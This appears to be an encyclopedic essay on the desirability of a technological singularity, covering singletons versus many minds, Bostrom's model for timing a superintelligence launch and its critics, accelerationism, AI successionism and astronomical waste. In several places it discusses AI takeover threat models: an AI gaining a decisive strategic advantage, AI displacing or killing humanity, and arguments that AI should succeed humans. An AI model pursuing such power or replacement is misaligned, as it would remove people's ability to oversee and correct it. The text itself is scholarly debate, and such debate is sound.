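# Whether a technological singularity is desirable, and whether many distinct minds are better than one

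## Singularities, singletons and monocultures: the terms of the debate

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by minds more capable than human ones, advances too fast for humans to predict or direct. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, science-fiction writers and futurists brought it to a wide public, and academic philosophers took it up late. Most of this writing is about whether and when a singularity will happen. Two other questions concern value. The first is whether it would be good to reach a singularity soon, later, by some chosen route, or never. The second is whether, after a singularity, a future of many distinct minds would be better than a future controlled by one agent or filled with copies of one kind of mind.

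The two questions are linked because the way a singularity comes about may decide who holds power after it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that whoever made the first breakthrough in artificial intelligence could use the lead to stop everyone else from catching up. If so, choosing how fast or by what route to reach a singularity also affects how many powers survive.

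### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which some quantity grows without bound, as 1/x does when x falls towards zero. The word entered this subject in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Later writers defined the word more precisely, in three different ways, so people who disagree about whether a singularity is desirable are sometimes talking about different events.

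In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Good described this process as an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

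The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the reasoning as premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The paper uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, where "soon" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops capable designers from building the next system. A nuclear war might stop them, as might a decision that a singularity would be a bad thing. The forecast therefore depends in part on what people think is desirable.

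Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose that processors double in speed with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but the process could still run a long way before it reached a physical limit. More speed also does not guarantee more intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a simulated society in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up together. He observes that the inhabitants would notice no change within their society, though the outside world would seem to slow down.

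Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what the machines improve. Better software alone can drive the first type, the second also needs better chip technology, and the third needs greater chip production as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building the factories needed to make more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate the software work first.

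Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted. In a 1983 article for *Omni*, quoted at length in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, because nobody could see past it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it a point where "our models must be discarded". He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", people linked to computers closely enough to count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb.

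Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), used chess to illustrate the strong form of the claim that greater intelligence blocks prediction. In his example, you can know where the chess program Deep Blue will move only if you play at its level. An online discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in which Vinge took part, began from a starker comparison, that posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects.

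In the chess example, a spectator who cannot foresee a single move of a strong program can still predict that it will win, because the spectator knows its goal. Similarly, the horizon could hide the details of what follows a singularity without hiding everything about the outcome. If it hid everything, nobody could call the outcome good or bad. Arguments about whether a singularity would be good therefore need at least as much foresight as the spectator has, and they depend heavily on what the new minds would want.

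The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" for accelerating change in general. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century's progress would have taken about twenty years at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first century's would take about twenty thousand. He held that growth stays finite and only looks vertical to unenhanced humans. He also expected people to merge with their technology, so that the superior minds would largely be continuations of human ones. He called the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian.

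Yudkowsky compares the three ideas in his post and finds that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old rhythm after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion, and that the result is foreseeable, which contradicts the horizon. Value judgements do not carry over easily from one idea to another, since a person can welcome a gradual merger of people with their tools and still dread a runaway sequence of machines designing machines.

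### One power or many

Bostrom borrowed the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

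A singleton need not be a single mind. A world dictatorship, an unchallengeable AI or a democratic world republic would all qualify. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a ruler, such as a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can detect and punish breaches, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may come to coordinate the whole world. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would prefer to avoid. Bostrom adds that a singleton, once formed, might last for ever. That possibility raises the danger of lock-in, in which values or institutions become so fixed that later generations cannot change them.

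In a multipolar world, several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest. In a singleton, one agent has a "decisive strategic advantage", which Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. Being somewhat smarter than one's rivals is not enough. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so a large increase in computing power may improve foresight only slightly. A temporary lead can still become permanent if its holder turns it into a decisive advantage before rivals catch up.

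Takahashi uses "multipolar" only for worlds in which a singleton is technically possible but treaties or rivalry prevent one, and uses "ecosystem" for worlds in which no agent could ever get far enough ahead to become one. The wider sense of "multipolar" covers both, but the distinction matters because a multipolar world that rests on treaties may need constant upkeep.

### How many powers, how many kinds of mind

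Variety is the separate matter of how much minds or lives differ in kind, and even a trillion minds may have very little of it. A monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with one crop, is a population made up almost entirely of copies or near copies of one kind of mind or life. Both a singleton and a multipolar world can be either uniform or diverse.

A world under a single power could still have varied inhabitants. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and a few other background conditions but is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Any mixture of cultures and designs could flourish under it. The machine might even create diversity deliberately if that served its goals.

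A single power can also govern many copies, as when an AI with a decisive advantage runs copies of itself wherever it needs to act. Takahashi's paper gives an engineering reason for this. No signal travels faster than light, so an agent spread over great distances responds slowly unless local copies can decide for it. It is not obvious how many minds such a world would contain. Hutter suggests that a tightly regulated society of conforming individuals, like an ant hill, might better count as one organism or collective mind.

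States, firms and people today differ in what they want and how they think, and none of them commands all the others. Software minds might add to this variety. Hutter expects life to become much more diverse once people can copy and modify minds cheaply. He quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's forecast of a "new Cambrian explosion of body and mind", a reference to the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago.

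The remaining combination is many powers running copies of one mind, as when rival governments each hand their decisions to a copy of the same AI model. Hutter describes a more extreme version in which simulated agents compete for computing resources, the successful ones spread, and the whole society converges on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that makes the best possible decisions given unlimited computation. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, so the agents would only approximate it as far as their hardware allowed. Their society would still be close to a monoculture, even though nobody ruled it.

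One of Bostrom's own examples seems to threaten this last combination. He counts it as a singleton if all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, since together they would then act as one agency. But agents with the same design can still have conflicting aims. Two copies of a selfish agent are rivals, because each wants the available resources for itself. Hutter's reward-seekers likewise remain competitors however alike they become, so they do not fit Bostrom's example. Two copies of an agent that wants the world to have as much forest as possible do fit it, because they want the same outcome and can work as one.

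An argument for dispersing power is not in itself an argument for variety, because someone who fears concentrated power might be content with a world of competing clones. Someone who values variety might even accept a singleton, if it protected that variety.

### What makes an outcome good

A thing has instrumental value if it brings about something good, and intrinsic value if it is good in itself. Growing ten varieties of potato has instrumental value because a blight that destroys one may spare the others. A treatment might one day end blight for ever, and a single variety might feed everyone as well as the ten did. If losing the other nine would still make the world worse, variety has intrinsic value too. Variety among minds may have instrumental value, because different kinds of mind may notice one another's mistakes or solve a wider range of problems. It is harder to say whether it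 has intrinsic value, and so whether a world of equally happy and equally able copies would lack anything.

Near the end of his paper, Hutter asks whether there are universal values or qualities that ought to survive. "Could it be diversity?" he writes, and he also suggests friendly AI and the survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it. He does not choose among them, and he holds that what is desirable is necessarily subjective. Elsewhere in the paper he predicts that easy copying will make life "less valuable", because people prize life partly for being hard to replace. This is a prediction about attitudes, and a mind's suffering might matter just as much even if the mind were easy to replace.

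People also disagree about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, how good an outcome is depends on how it affects particular people, here those now alive. On an impersonal view, it depends on the value the outcome contains, including the value of lives that might yet begin. Suppose that delaying a powerful technology by twenty years would cut the chance of human extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but that a billion people would meanwhile die of diseases the technology could have cured. For the eight billion people now alive, that one-percentage-point reduction would save 80 million lives on average, far fewer than the billion lost to delay, so a person-affecting view favours going ahead. If survival would also allow a trillion future people to live, the same reduction would add ten billion lives on average, and an impersonal view that counts them equally favours waiting.

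The best-known impersonal view is the total view, on which one population is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare. A monoculture of a thousand copies of one happy life contains as much welfare as a thousand different, equally happy lives, so the two populations are equally good on the total view. Anyone who thinks the copies are worse, all else equal, must amend or reject that view.

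The positions people take do not divide neatly along these distinctions. Some want superintelligence as soon as possible, because they think delay would mean more deaths and the loss of great benefits. Others want to manage the pace of growth so that understanding and institutions can keep up with the technology. Another group cares more about the order in which technologies are developed than about speed, and wants defensive and decentralising ones to come first. Critics reject both acceleration and management, some because they doubt that a singularity will happen.

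Advocates of a single dominant agent after a singularity hope that it would end arms races and other coordination failures. Defenders of many independent agents answer that if a single ruler turned out to be bad, nobody outside its control would be left to correct it. Some philosophers hold that variety among minds is good in itself, and the Saturation View offers a formal theory of how much it is worth. Sceptics ask whether competing minds would stay distinct for long, or keep any values that humans would recognise.

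## The case for reaching superintelligence soon

The most detailed argument for speed concerns people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, mostly from disease and the effects of ageing, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might find ways to prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of catastrophe existing people should accept, for their own sake, in exchange for that chance. Two other arguments do not depend on prolonging anyone's life. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) hold that growth in intelligence and energy use is good, or at least unstoppable. Some AI researchers and writers think that AI minds could be worthy heirs of humanity, so a future without humans would not necessarily be bad.

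Bostrom's earlier work treated reducing existential risk as the main priority because so many people might live in the future. In the 2026 paper, he counts only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

### A risky operation

Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery, while critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but refusing it is also a gamble, because without it the patient will probably die within months. If it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health.

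His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone at once. Let L₀ be the years that an average person has left without superintelligence, and L₁ the years that person could expect after a successful launch. Launching gives an average of (1 − p) × L₁ years and never launching gives L₀, so launching raises life expectancy when

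p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Both inputs are rough. Worldwide life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom rounds the difference to 40. The figure for L₁ is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at about 0.07 per cent a year, the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom told readers online that he had picked this number "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration.

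If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, the break-even risk would be about 97 per cent. It would still be 90 per cent if the new life expectancy were only 400 years. If superintelligence brought only a modest improvement in medicine, adding 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

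Developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom therefore supposes that people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one, while safety research shrinks the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If that chance starts at p₀ and declines continuously at rate k, it is p(t) = p₀e^(−kt) after t years, and an average person can expect to live for

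40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) years.

The first term is the life people enjoy before the launch. The second multiplies 1,400 years by the chance of surviving until the launch and by the chance that the launch goes well. Differentiating with respect to t shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). At that point, ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would remove as much expected life as a safer launch would add.

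If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 18.6 per cent. The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases, launching at the best time still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Faster progress lowers the threshold. If research halves the risk every year, the best time to launch comes when the risk is about 3.4 per cent, which takes 3.9 years from a start of 50 per cent. Very slow progress favours haste for a different reason, since people would die waiting for small gains. At 1 per cent a year the threshold is 69 per cent, so with an even chance of extinction the sum favours launching at once. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly but steadily. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year,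 the best wait is about 31 years. (The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years here, a slip that a reader found by recomputing the model.)

These calculations treat a year of life in the distant future as worth as much as next year. Many people care less about remote benefits, so Bostrom tests several discount rates, with a middle rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, against about 18 for the 40 years expected without superintelligence. The break-even risk in the simple model then drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because most of the added years are centuries away and count for little once discounted.

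Bostrom then adds two assumptions. The first is that life after a successful launch might be twice as good as life now, which gives a stronger reason not to wait. The second is that extra years might matter less to people the more of them they already have, which makes a gamble on a very long life less attractive. He models the second with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to x^0.74, so doubling x multiplies the value by about 1.7. The exponent comes from studies in health economics.

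The best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* change as follows when each assumption joins the ones before it:

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | at once | 1.1 years |
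| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | at once | 29.1 years | at once | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

When safety improves by 10 per cent a year or more, the answers in each row are within five years of one another. At 1 per cent a year they can differ by decades, and the best date then depends at least as much on attitudes to time and risk as on the technology.

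Averages also hide conflicts of interest. Old and sick people cannot wait as long as the young and healthy, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and Bostrom argues that their view favours an even earlier launch than the averages do. He also considers the opposing view that people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from more of it. If so, the young have the most at stake, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that this view confuses old age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but it doesn't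 show much about how anyone would value another thousand years.

### Building fast and pausing late

Safety research might speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) loosely for AI that is ready to launch, and he separates the time before AGI exists from any deliberate pause before its launch. Until AGI exists, researchers would have to work with weaker systems and guess at its design. Once it exists, they could test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help. He assumes they would then cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, after which progress would slow to 5 or 10 per cent a year and eventually to 2 per cent.

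Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause after arrival is about nine months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is exactly when the two fast periods end. Even at 99 per cent, the best pause is only 5.7 years. If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best plan for a 20 per cent starting risk would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this pattern "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and slowing down just before putting it to full use.

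Nobody has measured the burst of safety progress that the slogan depends on. If researchers learned about safety no faster with the finished system than without it, the only reason to hurry would be the deaths that occur during the wait.

Bostrom also considers tests of how dangerous a system is. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times in five. In the five-year case, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

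He is wary of pauses in practice. One that came too early might discredit later ones. Work might move into secret or military programmes, or chips and better algorithms might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates present leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years that often comes out best in his model.

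In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that critics might liken a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, since acting too early or too late does harm. Developers would also have to stop when the rewards for continuing were greatest.

### Objections to the sum

In footnote 21 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions that p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as for the chance that everyone does. A reader pointed out that the calculation then favours killing 97 per cent of humanity to extend the lives of the remaining 3 per cent, which almost everyone would reject. A hundred people with 40 years left each have 4,000 years in total, while killing 97 of them and giving the other three 1,400 years each would yield 4,200. The reader added that anyone with even slight concern for future generations should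 find a 97 per cent chance of extinction worse still, because it would probably leave no one to rebuild.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. His later models add other considerations, but he does not think even those are enough to support a policy by themselves. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were the same, and that a lottery with equal chances would still leave survivors and victims very unequal.

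The first answer is sound, though it means the 97 per cent figure has little practical use. The second is weaker, because a launch would also be something that particular people did to everyone else. The difference in inequality is real, but the gamble would make people equal mostly because everyone would die.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality, and he compared the view to not minding killing other people to live. Bostrom had already told another reader that he would not call the view correct or endorse it all things considered, though it might be one part of a better view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament". Habryka thought the paper still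 treated it as a reasonable basis for society's decisions. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments favour the living, but doubted that any politician would be indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive died happy.

The standard philosophical objection to person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, is the non-identity problem. Large decisions, such as when to begin a technological revolution, change who will be born. On these views, it seems permissible to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. Elliott, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, reports that a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion and that others have devised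 versions of the view that avoid it. Elliott then builds a new dilemma on the same problem. The person-affecting view is therefore a serious position in ethics, but a contested basis for a decision that puts humanity's survival at risk.

Bostrom's results also change considerably if people care even a little about future generations. One reader recomputed the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for those generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Launching at once was no longer best for any combination in the original table. When the reader raised the sacrifice to half, the best wait was always at least 28 years. The case for haste therefore depends on people giving future generations almost no weight, at least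 if superintelligence would bring the enormous lifespans that make the case attractive.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also objected that the sum measures existing people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences, including the wish of many people, himself among them, that humanity should continue. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for others who are alive, and suggests that old people's concern for the young roughly cancels young people's concern for the old. Häggström doubted that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He thought a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and found it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

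Jan Kulveit, another reader, had similarly complained that the surgery comparison seems to ignore the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform whoever has to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not justify a launch without consent. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation does not put anyone else in the hospital at risk.

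Häggström also accused Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that people should hurry, and the modest one is that this follows from a single ethical view. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible.

Other objections concern the model's assumption that either everyone lives a long life or everyone dies. Several readers worried about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of a life as bad as an ordinary life is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent. Another reader doubted that everyone would receive the new medicine. If only 3,000 billionaires did, the average human lifespan would rise by less than five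 hours.

Medical advances made without superintelligence would also weaken the case. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year when AGI arrived but before anyone released it, the best pause in the five-year case with an 80 per cent starting risk would rise from 2.2 to 7.4 years at a 3 per cent discount rate. At a 1.5 per cent rate, it would be 22 years. Bostrom agrees that success in longevity research, or in preserving bodies at low temperature for later revival, would favour waiting, but he notes that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

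### Growth as the direction of nature

Effective accelerationists offer a reason for speed that does not depend on people living longer. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who helped to found the movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, bases his argument on thermodynamics. Some physicists, notably Jeremy England, have proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Verdon extends the idea to living things, markets and civilisations. Intelligence helps them find and use more energy, so he expects thermodynamics to favour larger and more intelligent civilisations. He urges people to help bring such civilisations about, and has no particular attachment to their minds being biological.

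Applying the physics of driven molecules to stock markets is a large extrapolation. Even if the physics held at every scale, it would describe only what tends to happen, not whether it is good. A tumour also captures energy and grows. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, but that does not make it more valuable than that life. If energy use were the measure of value, a galaxy of automatic factories with nobody to enjoy their products would be as good as a galaxy of flourishing people who used the same power. Accelerationists who find that conclusion absurd must value something besides energy use, so they have to ask whether the fastest growth would produce it.

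The claim that growth is inevitable gives no reason to speed up AI. If nothing can slow AI down, nobody needs to be urged to speed it up, and if campaigns, laws and investment can change the pace, people still need a reason to choose a faster or slower one. Accelerationists can make the more careful claim that societies which refuse to grow will lose to those which do not. That may give each society a reason to keep up, but the resulting race can still end badly for all of them.

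The investor Marc Andreessen puts more weight on human welfare in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He credits technology and markets with the rise in living standards, calls for far more energy and intelligence, and compares deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. This is a better argument, because nearly everyone agrees that health and prosperity are good. It is also close to Bostrom's argument, but it leaves out the chance of catastrophe. When that chance is included, the fastest launch is not always best, even for people alive today.

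History may be a poor guide here too. Past growth needed human workers, so employers and governments had some reason to keep people healthy and educated. An economy of superintelligent machines might grow without human workers. Verdon has debated the direction of growth with Vitalik Buterin, who wants defensive technologies to come first.

### AI minds as heirs

Bostrom counts human extinction as the catastrophe. Häggström contrasts him on this point with "AI successionists", who would welcome AI replacing humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as the children of our minds in *Mind Children* (1988), and expected humans to fade away eventually, as parents do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, has argued that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He expects that researchers will eventually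 understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it determine the future of life.

The idea is attractive because it does not treat the human species as special. Parents do not usually want their children to remain like them in every respect, and few people wish that evolution had stopped at an earlier primate. If other minds could live richer lives than ours, it would be parochial to value them less because they ran on silicon.

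The conclusion follows only if those minds are conscious, or have some other property that makes their lives matter. Otherwise nothing could go well or badly for them. Intelligence alone does not guarantee such a property, and Faggella makes consciousness one of his requirements. Their lives must also be good, and their aims must be worth carrying on, which would not be true of a superintelligence that devoted whole galaxies to some trivial purpose.

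The comparison with children also assumes a peaceful transfer. Parents hand over control gradually, to children who share their biology and grow up among them. If a machine killed eight billion people to take control, that would not be inheritance. Successionists therefore need people alive today to live out their lives, or at least to agree to the change. Sutton's prediction about power gives no assurance of either.

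This argument is hard to combine with Bostrom's. On his person-affecting view, AI minds that do not yet exist count for nothing, and their arrival cannot compensate anyone now alive for being killed. The successor argument depends on an impersonal view, on which the quality of future minds matters a great deal. A few decades' delay would then take away very little of a future that might last billions of years, while a small improvement in the character of the first superintelligence could affect all of it. Faggella opposes a race to build AGI because he thinks a hurried project is unlikely to produce a successor worth having.

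## The case for managing the pace of growth

People who want to manage the pace of growth agree with accelerationists that technology has made life better and could make it far better. They disagree about how fast it should advance, and would choose the speed by weighing the benefits of faster progress against its dangers. The best-known argument on their side starts from an estimate that the losses from delay are enormous.

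### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced technology could use each star's energy to perform 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind would take 10¹⁷ a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would forgo about 10³⁸ lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. If only biological people are possible, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

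Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even on the total view. Extinction would remove the entire future, whereas a delay removes only a tiny part of it because galaxies last for billions of years.

Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, each year would be equally good, and humanity has a probability P of getting that far. Raising P by one percentage point adds, on average, 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or ten million good years. A delay of d years loses at most d good years on average, because P cannot exceed 1. The extra safety is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years, and almost twenty million if P starts at one half.

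Bostrom argued that the conclusion holds not only on the pure total view but on any view that adds up value across people and times, whether that value is pleasure, friendship or noble character. It could hold even if variety were part of what makes a future good and each extra person added less of it, as long as some other important part of value kept growing with the number of people. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss of humanity's whole future, not for the value lost through delay.

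The ten-million-year figure depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many stars there are. If a spacefaring civilisation still faced a 1-in-10,000 chance of destruction every year, it would last 10,000 years on average, and raising the chance of reaching that stage by one percentage point would justify a delay of a century or two. That is still far longer than the months or years debated in AI policy. Discounting reduces the acceptable delay even more, to only a year or two for a society that values each year's welfare 1 per cent less than the previous year's.

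Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum deny that this arithmetic is a reason to slow AI. An AI that displaced humanity might settle the stars itself, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave them unused. If the AI did settle them, the loss on the total view would be only the difference in value between its future and the one people would have created.

This objection lowers the stakes less than it might seem. If the AI's future would be 90 per cent as good as the human one, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk is still worth a million years of delay. At 99.9 per cent, it is worth 10,000 years. Haste makes sense only if the AI's future would be at least as good, or if people know so little about either future that the expected difference is close to zero. Critics can reply that humans might not fill the galaxies with happy lives either, since few people want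 to. But people who remain in control can change their minds after learning more and could still hand power to other minds later, whereas a takeover might be irreversible.

Another objection is that slowing AI may not make it safer. This one is harder to answer because *Astronomical Waste* gives the value of reducing existential risk by a percentage point but doesn't explain how to do it. If a pause raised the risk by a point, the same calculation would count just as heavily against pausing. The argument therefore supports whatever pace is safest, which might be fast.

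Critics also object to letting hypothetical people outweigh patients whom earlier AI medicine could have saved. They are disputing the impersonal view itself, and Bostrom accepted in 2003 that a person-affecting view would give more weight to speed.

The two views can give very different answers. Suppose safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining AI risk each year, and humanity runs a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a safe superintelligence would end. If only survival matters, waiting another year is worthwhile while a tenth of the AI risk is more than 0.1 per cent, so developers should launch when the risk reaches about 1 per cent. In Bostrom's 2026 model, with the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch was when the risk reached about 18.6 per cent.

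### When the end comes sooner too

*Astronomical Waste* treats delay as a loss because the stars keep burning whether or not anyone uses their energy. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if the end of civilisation depends on progress. He imagines moving everything forward by a year, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms. He plots the quality of life against time and treats the area under the curve as the value of the future, a method he develops in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

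Suppose humanity has five years left, whose quality would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. If the end has a fixed date, as it would with an approaching asteroid, advancing progress by a year gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 20. People skip the worst year and gain a better one at the end. But the end may instead come from an invention that inevitably destroys its inventors. Faster progress would bring that invention forward as well, leaving 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14. People would reach the good years sooner, but they would get no more of them and would lose the first year.

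This holds for any such curve, however steeply it rises, as long as life in the skipped year was worth living. Historians can show that progress has made people healthier and richer, but their evidence does not settle whether progress has also brought the end closer. Economists often miss the problem because they model progress as continuing forever. Ord, who calls himself an advocate for progress, does not try to decide which kind of ending is more likely.

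However, the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the final year would be a hundred times as good as this one, advancing progress by a year gains 99 times this year's value if the end date is fixed, and loses this year's value if progress brings the end forward. Advancing progress would then be a good bet unless the chance that it causes the end were above 99 per cent. Ord's argument is therefore not a strong case for slowing everything down, but it undermines the assumption that faster progress must be better. It also leaves open whether some kinds of progress should come before others.

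### When to switch the AI off

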